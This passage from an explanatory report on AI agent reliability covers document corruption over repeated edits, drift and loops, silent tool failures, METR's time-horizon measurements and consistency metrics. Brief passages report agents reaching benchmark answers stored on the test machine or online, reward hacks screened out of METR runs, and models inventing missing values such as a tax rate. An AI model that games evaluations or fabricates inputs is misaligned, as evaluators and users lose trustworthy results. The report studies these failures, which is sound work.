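The kind of damage also depends on the model. Weaker models mainly delete content, which a reader may notice because the document gets shorter. The best models mostly alter content instead, so a ledger might still have every entry but with some of the amounts wrong.

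Results differ greatly between fields. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it scores at least 98% after twenty edits. Of the 19 models they tested, 17 met that standard in Python, the only one of the 52 fields where most models did. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in just 11 fields. Models did worse on earnings statements, fiction and music notation than on Python. The billing company therefore has less reason to worry about the code than about the price lists and customer letters that go with it.

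Scores were lower with longer documents and longer runs. GPT-5.4 ended at 91% on documents of 1,000 tokens but at 60% on documents of 10,000. When Laban and colleagues extended the runs to a hundred edits, its score fell to 59%, although the losses slowed. Removing the unneeded files raised its score after twenty edits from 71.5% to 77.8%.

Tools did not prevent this kind of damage in tests by Laban and colleagues. The four models they tested with tools all did worse than without them, and GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. Tools let an agent change one line of a file without rewriting the rest, but GPT-5.4 still wrote out files by hand in about half of its edits instead of changing them with code. The scaffold was basic, so one built for precise edits might do better.

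Newer models clearly reduce the damage. OpenAI's best score rose from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4, in versions released 16 months apart, and models released since March 2026 may do better. Reasoning alone made no obvious difference. The reasoning model o3 scored slightly lower than GPT-4.1, which answers directly, though the two also differ in other ways.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a response to discussion of the research, describes the work as a controlled evaluation of how well models preserve information. Nobody looks at the document between edits, whereas a real user would catch some of the damage. The test covers only changes that a model can reverse, and it deliberately leaves out easy ones. Splitting and merging whole documents was among the hardest work, and many everyday edits are smaller.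 But real documents are often longer and real instructions less complete, which would probably make the results worse.

### Loops and drift from the goal

Agents also fail by repeating the same actions. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which coding agents in long conversations reread files they had already processed, repeated commands that had failed and wrote unnecessary summaries. All of this adds text to the context and makes the useful parts harder to find. In another 2025 study, web agents completed 40–50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% of the same tasks when they came within a longer history. The information the agents needed was still in the context. They failed mostly because they lost track of the goal or got stuck in loops.

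Telling an agent not to repeat itself may not help. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) tested such an instruction on agents that search the web. The share of successive searches that were effectively the same fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for a Qwen model, but rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5.

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on drift. The benchmark contains 327 questions about a simulated shop, such as the status of a customer's refund, and 1,665 tools for answering them. The agent can't see the full list of tools, so it has to describe what it needs to a search function, which returns up to 30 tools at a time. Each tool turns some facts into others, for instance an order number into a delivery date, and every question requires a chain of at least five calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77% correctly, DeepSeek V4 Flash 63% and GPT-5.4 52%.

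In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent obtained at least one useful fact, then made an unproductive call and never made progress again. Liu and colleagues call this irrecoverable drift. Before 78% of the unproductive calls in failed runs, the agent had already found a tool that would have moved it forward, so a lack of suitable tools was usually not the reason. Agents tended to choose tools from their latest searches, but the useful one had often turned up much earlier.

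Only 3% of the failures Liu and colleagues studied involved an agent that got back on track and then failed anyway. They conclude that agents rarely recover from drift, but the figure doesn't measure how often agents recover, because it leaves out every run that recovered and went on to succeed. A run also counts as irrecoverable drift if the agent gives up after one bad call. Giving up too soon explains only part of the problem, though. In a harder version of the test, the researchers told agents to keep looking each time they stopped with a wrong answer, up to five times, and most models improved by less than five percentage points.

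More recent models still do worse on long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks expected to take a person under 45 minutes, but no model completed more than 10% of those expected to take 137 to 163 minutes. Failures clustered where the agent had to deal with hidden state. The results don't show how many of these runs drifted, and longer tasks may also contain harder steps.

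### Tools that return wrong answers

Some errors begin with the agent's own tool calls. Albayaydh and colleagues list several kinds, including calls to functions that do not exist, missing calls, and arguments with the wrong name, type or value. When an instruction leaves out a necessary detail, models tend to invent a plausible value instead of asking. In the billing job, an agent that wasn't given one region's tax rate might make one up.

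The strongest models now make few plainly invalid tool calls, though a valid call can still return a wrong result. In PlanBench-XL, 0.7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's calls broke the tools' rules, compared with 18% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

To test this, Liu and colleagues replaced some of the tools an agent needed, always leaving at least one way to reach the answer. Some replacements returned an error message, some did a different but related job, and others returned a wrong value with no warning, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund. These silent failures did the most harm to every model in the comparison. Agents never used an error message as an input to a later call, but they passed on the wrong value from a silent failure in 42% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 56%.

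Accuracy fell most when the only remaining route to the answer was long. GPT-5.4 scored 52% with all tools working, about 30% when a single route remained, and 11% when that route was the longest available.

A false confirmation can do similar harm. In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues froze agents just after they had changed a database in a set of simulated apps, then undid some of the changes and altered some of the messages reporting the result. When the change was missing, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 45% of tasks if the message correctly reported a failure, but 28% if it reported success. When the change was in place, a false report of failure lowered their success rate from 49% to 38%. For most of the six other models tested, the effect of a success message also depended on whether it was true.

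Neither experiment shows how often tools fail silently in practice. In the app tests, all 72 database changes reported as successful in the original runs had taken place, so the researchers had to create the mismatch themselves. The shop in PlanBench-XL is also invented, and a refund status of "tuna" is easier to spot than most real faults, such as a tool returning last year's tax rate.

Models also differ in how they end a run that has gone wrong. In PlanBench-XL with all the tools working, 77% of GPT-5.4's failures ended with a reply that it couldn't find the answer, although it had been told that every task had a solution. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without reaching an answer in 91% of its failures. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a wrong value as its answer in 59% of its failures, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 82%.

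## How long a task models can finish, and how that has changed since 2019

The experiments on drift and damaged documents each isolate one kind of fault. METR instead gives agents whole tasks and records how often they succeed, regardless of why they fail. Its estimates start with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February 2019, so they also show how much models have improved since then.

### How METR measures a time horizon

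METR begins by collecting tasks whose results a program can score. Its Time Horizon 1.1 set, from January 2026, has 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a program to sort items into categories. They take people from a second to 30 hours. Some belong to families of up to twenty similar tasks.

METR then pays professionals to do the tasks and times them, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the agents. Fithian notes that about four people attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task's human time is four hours, while the ordinary average would be five. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

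METR then tries each model on a small practice set to choose a suitable scaffold, and runs the resulting agent on every task in the main set, usually six to eight times. Each run has a time limit and a token limit. Software and human reviewers search the results for reward hacks, and METR changes the scores of runs where they find one.

The last step is to fit METR's curve to the agent's successes and failures. As before, T is the 50% horizon, t is a task's human time and β sets the slope:

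success = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β).

This is a logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of human time, an S-shape that falls from nearly 100% on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest. METR's software finds the values of T and β that make the agent's results most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family, so that twenty similar tasks don't dominate the fit. METR then reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

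For example, METR first put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 137 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.8. With that slope, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.75, so GPT-5 would succeed on about 36% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon. Its predicted success rate is 66% on one-hour tasks and 27% on eight-hour tasks, the length of the billing job. These rates are averages over many tasks of the same length, and the rate on any one task may be very different.

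*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles, and notes that the method's curve summarises results without explaining why agents fail. An exponential curve, like the one in Ord's half-life model, ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons.

### Horizons from GPT-2 to late 2026

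METR has estimated both horizons for models released over seven years. The figures in this table come from two versions of its task set, because METR didn't rerun the oldest models when it revised the tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Task set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | under 1 second | Original |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 2 seconds | Original |
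| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds | Original |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | Revised |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | Original |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | just over 1 hour | Revised |

Going from two seconds to twelve hours takes a little more than 14 doublings, or about one every six months. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential trend fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

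Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon became about 200 times as long and the 80% horizon about 100 times as long. The company with the billing job would probably care more about the 80% horizon, which was only about an hour of human work for the best model of early 2026.

Growth has also sped up. On the revised tasks, METR found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024.

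Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update in November 2026. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones and shows that some AI capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

### Estimates that METR later revised

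METR has changed its published horizons several times. In January 2026 it enlarged the task set from 170 to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, in many cases because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. It also changed the software it uses to run the tests, which had only a small effect.

| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, revised tasks | Change |
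|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

The revision lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, so progress across the same set of models appeared faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Most of the revised figures were within the original error ranges, but GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from a little over two hours to more than three and a half, even though the model hadn't changed.

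In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its software had penalised steep slopes (regularisation), which made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve stays higher on long tasks, which inflated the strongest models' 50% horizons. METR reports that removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

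### Work that a program can't score

Automatic scoring leaves out a lot of valuable work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found faster improvement on three measures of AI ability, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up in fields where answers are harder to check.

One likely reason is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to a good score. This works well when a program can score thousands of attempts within minutes, but less well for decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

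METR's November 2026 update therefore included work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and the METR researchers who graded the designs considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models are nevertheless getting better at this work. METR rated the best designs from a year earlier as clearly below its bar, but it rates designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline above it. These ratings show the direction of change but can't be converted into a doubling time. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-score work to remain difficult to establish.

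The billing job mostly resembles the tasks on which models have improved fastest, because a computer can compare the new invoices with the old ones. Deciding whether to replace the payment library at all, or to wait a year for a better one, would be closer to the work METR found models weak at.

### Too few tasks that the best models fail

METR needs tasks that an agent often fails to estimate the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. By early 2026, it was running out of such tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take a human more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

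The 95% confidence interval for its 50% horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice as long as the longest task in the set, so it depends on extending the curve far beyond any data.

The same uncertainty looks smaller as a success rate. If the slope of the curve stays fixed, a 12-hour horizon implies that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds on 56% of eight-hour tasks. A horizon of 5.3 hours implies 44%, and one of 66 hours implies 77%. The company would want to check the agent's work in all three cases.

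When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that task set. For some later models, it has relied on other kinds of evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, based mainly on information from Anthropic and on a single task in which the agent tries to speed up the training of a small language model.

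The small number of tasks was a problem even before the set was nearly exhausted. *how to game the metr plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that this criticism applies to the estimates for individual models. The case for exponential growth also draws on the six preceding years and on similar trends in other datasets.

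A few tasks can change a model's 50% horizon by hours. Without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the revised set, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models, the change is only 5–10%. METR traced nearly all of the difference to a handful of public machine-learning tasks, including one that Claude Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Claude Opus 4.6 completed every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Claude Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate because the model is good at optimisation problems in general.

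### How the choice of curve changes the result

Agents occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few seconds, though a logistic curve implies that they almost never do. The curve can fit these failures only by becoming flatter overall, which also raises the predicted success rate on long tasks.

This can make a better agent look worse. In one experiment, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, but its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

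METR tried about a dozen other ways of drawing the curve, including some that make no assumption about its shape. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The published figures may therefore overstate the gap between the two horizons.

Curves with the same slope for every model best predicted results on unseen families of tasks. Estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

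Fithian's reanalysis instead keeps a common slope but drops the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. The new curves predicted held-out results better than a shared-slope logistic curve did on all twelve scores Fithian used. They also showed the flat stretch in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes mentioned earlier.

This mainly affects older models. For models with 50% horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the horizon changed substantially, and for some it moved outside METR's original error range. A rise from 4 to 15 minutes looks like almost two doublings on METR's chart, but it may reflect only a small gain in ability. The eight-hour billing job is well above the flat stretch.

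Fithian does not dispute the exponential growth. The reanalysis also scored each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes or hours. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore track general ability on its tasks quite well, even where the number of minutes is misleading.

The same problem could return with longer tasks. Nobody knows whether difficulty rises steadily as tasks lengthen from, say, 30 to 100 hours, and a standard logistic fit would not show a second range where it stays flat.

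### Whether the human times are right

People differ greatly in how fast they work. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The data are weakest for the longest tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks listed at eight hours or more.

Errors of this size inflate the 50% horizons of the best models, because the tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately ones whose length METR overestimated, just as the highest scores in an exam include some lucky guesses. One correction that METR tried would lower these horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range from no effect to a 60% reduction. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%.

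METR's decision to leave out failed human attempts has the opposite effect. If one programmer finishes a task in three hours and two others give up after six, METR records three hours, although the task would probably take most programmers much longer. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises models' horizons by 28–47%. METR excluded them because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty.

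*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* goes further and proposes comparing agents' success rates with people's. The 50% and 80% levels are the same for every task, but even skilled people fail at some long tasks. If only half of the professionals succeed on a ten-hour task, an agent that succeeds half the time has matched them. This comparison is a fair way to judge whether agents have caught up with people, but the absolute success rate is still more useful to the company, which needs to know how often the new billing code will be wrong.

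### Why the trend is more certain than the horizons

If METR had overstated how long each task takes humans by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be. The doubling time would stay the same, because GPT-2's horizon would be off by the same factor as the latest model's.

ErnestScribbler's check in November 2026 supports this. It carried the uncertainty in human task times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. They would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were, as a group, faster or slower than usual by about as much as individuals differ from one another.

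Only an error that changes with task length would alter the doubling time. For example, METR might have given its hardest tasks to its best programmers, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and the newest models' horizons too low. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised a related concern that errors in the times for long tasks, most of which are estimated, could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

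A twofold error confined to the longest tasks would add or remove one doubling. That would make little difference to the rate estimated from the 14 doublings since 2019, but it would change the rate estimated from a single recent year, with about four doublings, by a quarter.

Future growth is also uncertain, even if the past trend is stable. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four plausible growth curves to METR's data. The curves match the results so far about equally well but lead to very different forecasts.

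### What a time horizon leaves out

One of the original study's main contributors later published a list of its limits, because readers were taking the numbers too literally. Claude Opus 4.5's estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, but according to the list, the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because all models are tested on much the same tasks, but a lead of 10% or 20% over the previous best model still means very little.

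Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR found that they were about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen, partly because models perceived images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about two minutes for the physical task of making coffee.

For some work, the time a person needs predicts a model's success poorly or not at all, so a time horizon for that work would be close to meaningless. OpenAI found no link between the price of a freelance software job and how often a model could do it, although expensive jobs should generally take longer. Fithian cites similar problems with understanding videos and a broad range of paid work.

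METR's tasks are also neater than most jobs, and its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Developers train their models on large numbers of tasks that a program can score, so METR finds it hard to write such tasks without overstating how well agents will do elsewhere. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google point to much shorter horizons in everyday work.

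METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly because it estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Even then, a model with a 99% success rate would fail only about three of the 300, and the set might lack the kind of task that causes failures in practice. Faulty tasks would also distort the measurement. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

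This matters because some work is worth handing over only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when errors have serious consequences and are hard to detect. Doubling the horizon also does not necessarily halve the work left for people. An agent may need help half as often but run into more complicated problems, which take longer to fix.

The measure may also stop making sense for very long projects. In January 2026, Cotra expected the best model's horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra was guessing over 100 hours on tasks like METR's and had begun to doubt what such a number would mean. Colleagues can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but teams routinely divide a project that would take one person several months into pieces of a few days or weeks. Most such projects may therefore be collections of shorter tasks.

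If that were entirely true, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete projects of any size by dividing them up. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because people on a large project also rely on a shared understanding that isn't in their written plans. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough to do without that understanding might take two months. Cunningham has suggested measuring large projects by how long a whole team would need, which would give less credit for work that many people can do at once.

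## Whether a model succeeds every time it is asked

A 50% time horizon of eight hours could mean that an agent always succeeds at half of all eight-hour jobs, or that it has a 50% chance of succeeding at each one. METR's curve looks the same in both cases, but the two cases require different plans.

Suppose the billing company also wants an agent to answer refund requests, which come in ten equally common types. Two candidates both handle 70% of requests correctly. One is steady: it always gets seven types right and always gets the other three wrong, such as refunds in a foreign currency. The other is erratic, with a 70% chance of getting any type of request right. The company can send the steady agent's three difficult types to its staff, but it has to check all of the erratic agent's answers.

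Pass@k and pass^k distinguish the two agents. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p and its runs are independent, its pass@k on that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k and its pass^k is p^k. The pass@k and pass^k for a whole test are averages over its tasks.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 70% | 70% |
| At least one success in eight tries (pass@8) | 70% | 99.99% |
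| Eight successes in eight tries (pass^8) | 70% | 6% |
| Tasks with mixed results in eight tries | 0% | 94% |

If eight customers send the same request, the erratic agent will almost certainly mishandle some of them. But it is the better choice for the billing migration, because the company can test eight versions and keep one that works. If the steady agent can't do a job, all eight of its versions will be bad.

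### Measuring the difference between runs

Average success always lies between pass^k and pass@k, which *Claw-Eval* (2026) describes as lower and upper bounds on a model's performance. A wide gap between them means that the agent can do some tasks but not dependably.

When a test gives partial credit, researchers can also measure the spread, which *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) defines as the highest score minus the lowest across repeated attempts at the same task. In one group of 18 data-analysis tasks, an agent failed every task three times, so its pass@3 and pass^3 were both zero, but its best and worst scores still differed by 0.20 on average. The spread can be much larger on a single task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. A Doubao model scored 0.10 all three times, so its spread was zero even though it did poorly.

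Another measure is the share of tasks that change between pass and fail when the whole test is run again. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 small tasks on web pages in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed result, with equal numbers changing in each direction. If the model had had the same 52.5% chance of passing every task, about half would have changed.

Some of this variation remains even when developers turn off the randomness in how a model picks its next token, a setting called temperature zero. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of 980 web-development tasks had different results in two runs at that setting. Rabanser and colleagues attribute such differences to the provider's hardware, where rounding can vary with the number of other requests the servers are handling.

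A handful of runs is weak evidence of high reliability. At the usual 95% confidence level, an agent that succeeds eight times in a row could still have a failure rate of 31%. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 consecutive successes. Comparing two agents also takes many runs if their success rates are close. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites Bjarnason and colleagues, who calculated that on a 500-task coding benchmark, detecting a two-point improvement in average success takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark, and a one-point improvement about 36.

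### How consistent agents are

Real agents fall between the steady agent and the erratic one. GPT-5's three-way split on METR's tasks of about two hours, described earlier, corresponds to a pass^6 of about 33% and a pass@6 of about 67%. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would have a pass^6 of 2% and a pass@6 of 98%.

When a third of tasks always succeed, a third always fail and a third vary, one trial run of a task is a good predictor of the next. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time on each of the tasks that vary, so that its average across all tasks is 50%. The chance that it succeeds on a second try is then 83% if the first try succeeded and only 17% if it failed. So if the company reruns its failed jobs, only a few will succeed on the second or third attempt.

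*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an older result from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded on 61% of single attempts at shop requests, but it succeeded on all eight attempts for only 25% of the requests. If its chance of success had been 61% on every request, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts only 2% of the time.

Newer agents can still be inconsistent on hard work. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro three times on problems from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. The agent solved 18 of the 32 easy problems at least once, but only 7 all three times. It solved 11 of the 34 hard problems at least once, but only one all three times. For agents working without a memory of earlier tasks, *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports that the share of tasks solved at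 least once in three attempts (pass@3) is often more than 20 percentage points higher than the share solved in all three (pass^3).

On short tasks, one of the strongest recent models is close to the steady agent. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. It fully completed 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times out of five, and six tasks never. Four extra attempts raised its success rate only from 87.2% to 88%. Its actions still varied between runs. For example, it cleaned up a list of film titles correctly all five times, but took between two and seven rounds of actions to do so. When the researchers made the computer respond faster, the number of tasks with mixed results rose from two to five.

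These tasks took the agent about 90 seconds and six rounds of actions on average, so the result doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra would be as consistent over an eight-hour job. Consistency also depends on the kind of work. *DMAIC-Bench* sorts its tasks by whether the agent should go ahead, change course or stop. Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on the tasks where it should stop than on those where it should go ahead, while GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on the go-ahead tasks.

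### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the broadest attempt to measure reliability separately from average success. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have to show that a system fails rarely and in known ways.

| Dimension | What the study measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and use similar amounts of time and money |
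| Robustness | How much of its success rate an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or the instructions have different wording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm this could do |

The study uses two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks in which agents change bookings and issue refunds for simulated customers. The Princeton group kept only 26 of these because other researchers had found errors in the rest. They ran every task five times, tried five rewordings of each instruction, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

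Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on each task. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all of them have the same outcome, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if only three do. An agent that fails every run therefore gets a perfect score on this measure. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is kept separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

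The final version covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 24 months. Accuracy, the share of tasks done correctly, rose steadily. Overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA.

The gap has not narrowed in the project's later results. The group's February 2026 preprint covered models released up to January, and Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has since added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four are noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but their reliability has improved much more slowly. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker doesn't cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

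The update also corrected the consistency measure. The preprint's formula gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored no better than one that succeeded three times. The group found that agents could reach GAIA's answers, some in a file on the test computer and others on websites that host the benchmark. They blocked access to these answers and added a missing piece of software whose absence had made agents fail every task with a certain type of spreadsheet. Such a fault lowers accuracy but makes an agent look more consistent.

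With the corrected measure, the best agents look less erratic than the study's summary suggests. Princeton still describes outcome consistency as low, but the four most accurate agents on its leaderboard score between 0.81 and 0.87. The agent that scored 0.87 had mixed results over five runs on between about 14% and 20% of tasks. Its accuracy is 79%, and an agent with a 79% chance of succeeding on each task would score only about 0.47, so most of the leaderboard agent's failures must fall on particular tasks, as GPT-5's did in METR's tests. Mixed results on one task in six are still a serious problem for a company that has to treat every customer correctly.

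The slow growth of the overall reliability score is also hard to interpret, because reliability and accuracy use different scales. On the leaderboard, accuracy runs from 17% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Most agents already scored close to the maximum on handling tool failures and changed formats, so that part of the reliability score had little room to rise.

The results on confidence are more worrying for anyone who wants to divide work between people and an agent. If an erratic agent reported low confidence on the tasks it was about to get wrong, a company could send those tasks to its staff. Agents' average confidence has moved closer to their average success rate, but an agent that reports 80% confidence on every request and gets 80% of them right doesn't help anyone find the wrong ones. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes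 from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models had some ability to separate the two, but this ability has not clearly improved and has declined in some recent models.

Rewording an instruction often did more damage than a failing tool. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in every run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

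The study has only 26 τ-bench tasks, so an agent's consistency score there drops by 0.04 if its five results on a single task split three to two instead of all matching. The study also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and other scaffolds might give different results. An AI model, GPT-4o, judged the safety of each run.

### Reliability on longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues varied the length of the work, which neither of Princeton's benchmarks was designed to do. They sorted 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing into four groups by the estimated time a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and over two hours. Ten open-weight models tried each task three times with each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

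With the simpler scaffold, average success on a single attempt fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. GLM-4.5 Air ranked first on the shortest tasks, with 95%, but fourth on the longest, with 67%. The other scaffold gave the agent a notepad for important observations. On tasks over half an hour, the notepad did not clearly help any model and made six worse.

Khanal and colleagues also give partial credit by dividing each task into three to six weighted subtasks. In a task to speed up slow database code, for example, finding the cause earns 0.25 and a working fix earns 0.35. The partial-credit scores, averaged over all ten models, fell much faster in software than in document processing.

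| Kind of work | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30 min–2 h | Over 2 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

How long these tasks take a person is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The steep decline in software comes mainly from the weaker models. On tasks over half an hour, Kimi K2.5 completed 82% of the software work and 84% of the document work, while Llama 3.3 70B completed 12% of the software work and 54% of the document work.

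Some of the decline may come from the limits the experiment placed on each run. The researchers stopped runs that used too many steps, took in more than 120,000 tokens or repeated the same tool call too often. Long software tasks need the most calls, so they were probably the most likely to hit these limits. In addition, most of the human times are estimates.

Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than a constant failure rate would predict, but their results don't show this per minute of human time. They treat tasks of 5 to 30 minutes as twice as long as those under 5 minutes, and tasks of 30 minutes to two hours as four times as long. If the longest tasks are at least six times as long, as the time limits imply, a constant failure rate would give Qwen3 30B a success rate of at most 19% on them, and it scored 22%.

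Another of their measures compares the variance in success on tasks over 30 minutes with the variance on shorter tasks, and they interpret a large increase as a sign of capability. The variance more than doubled for the four strongest models and shrank for the weakest, but these changes follow almost entirely from the average success rates. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded on 94% of the shorter tasks and 83% of the longer ones. That drop alone multiplies the variance by 2.4, and the reported figure is 2.6. Weak models went from failing often to failing nearly always, so their results varied less.

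Khanal and colleagues claim that strong models break down more often. They report "meltdowns" in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, compared with 0–4% for the other eight models. They suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes get out of control.

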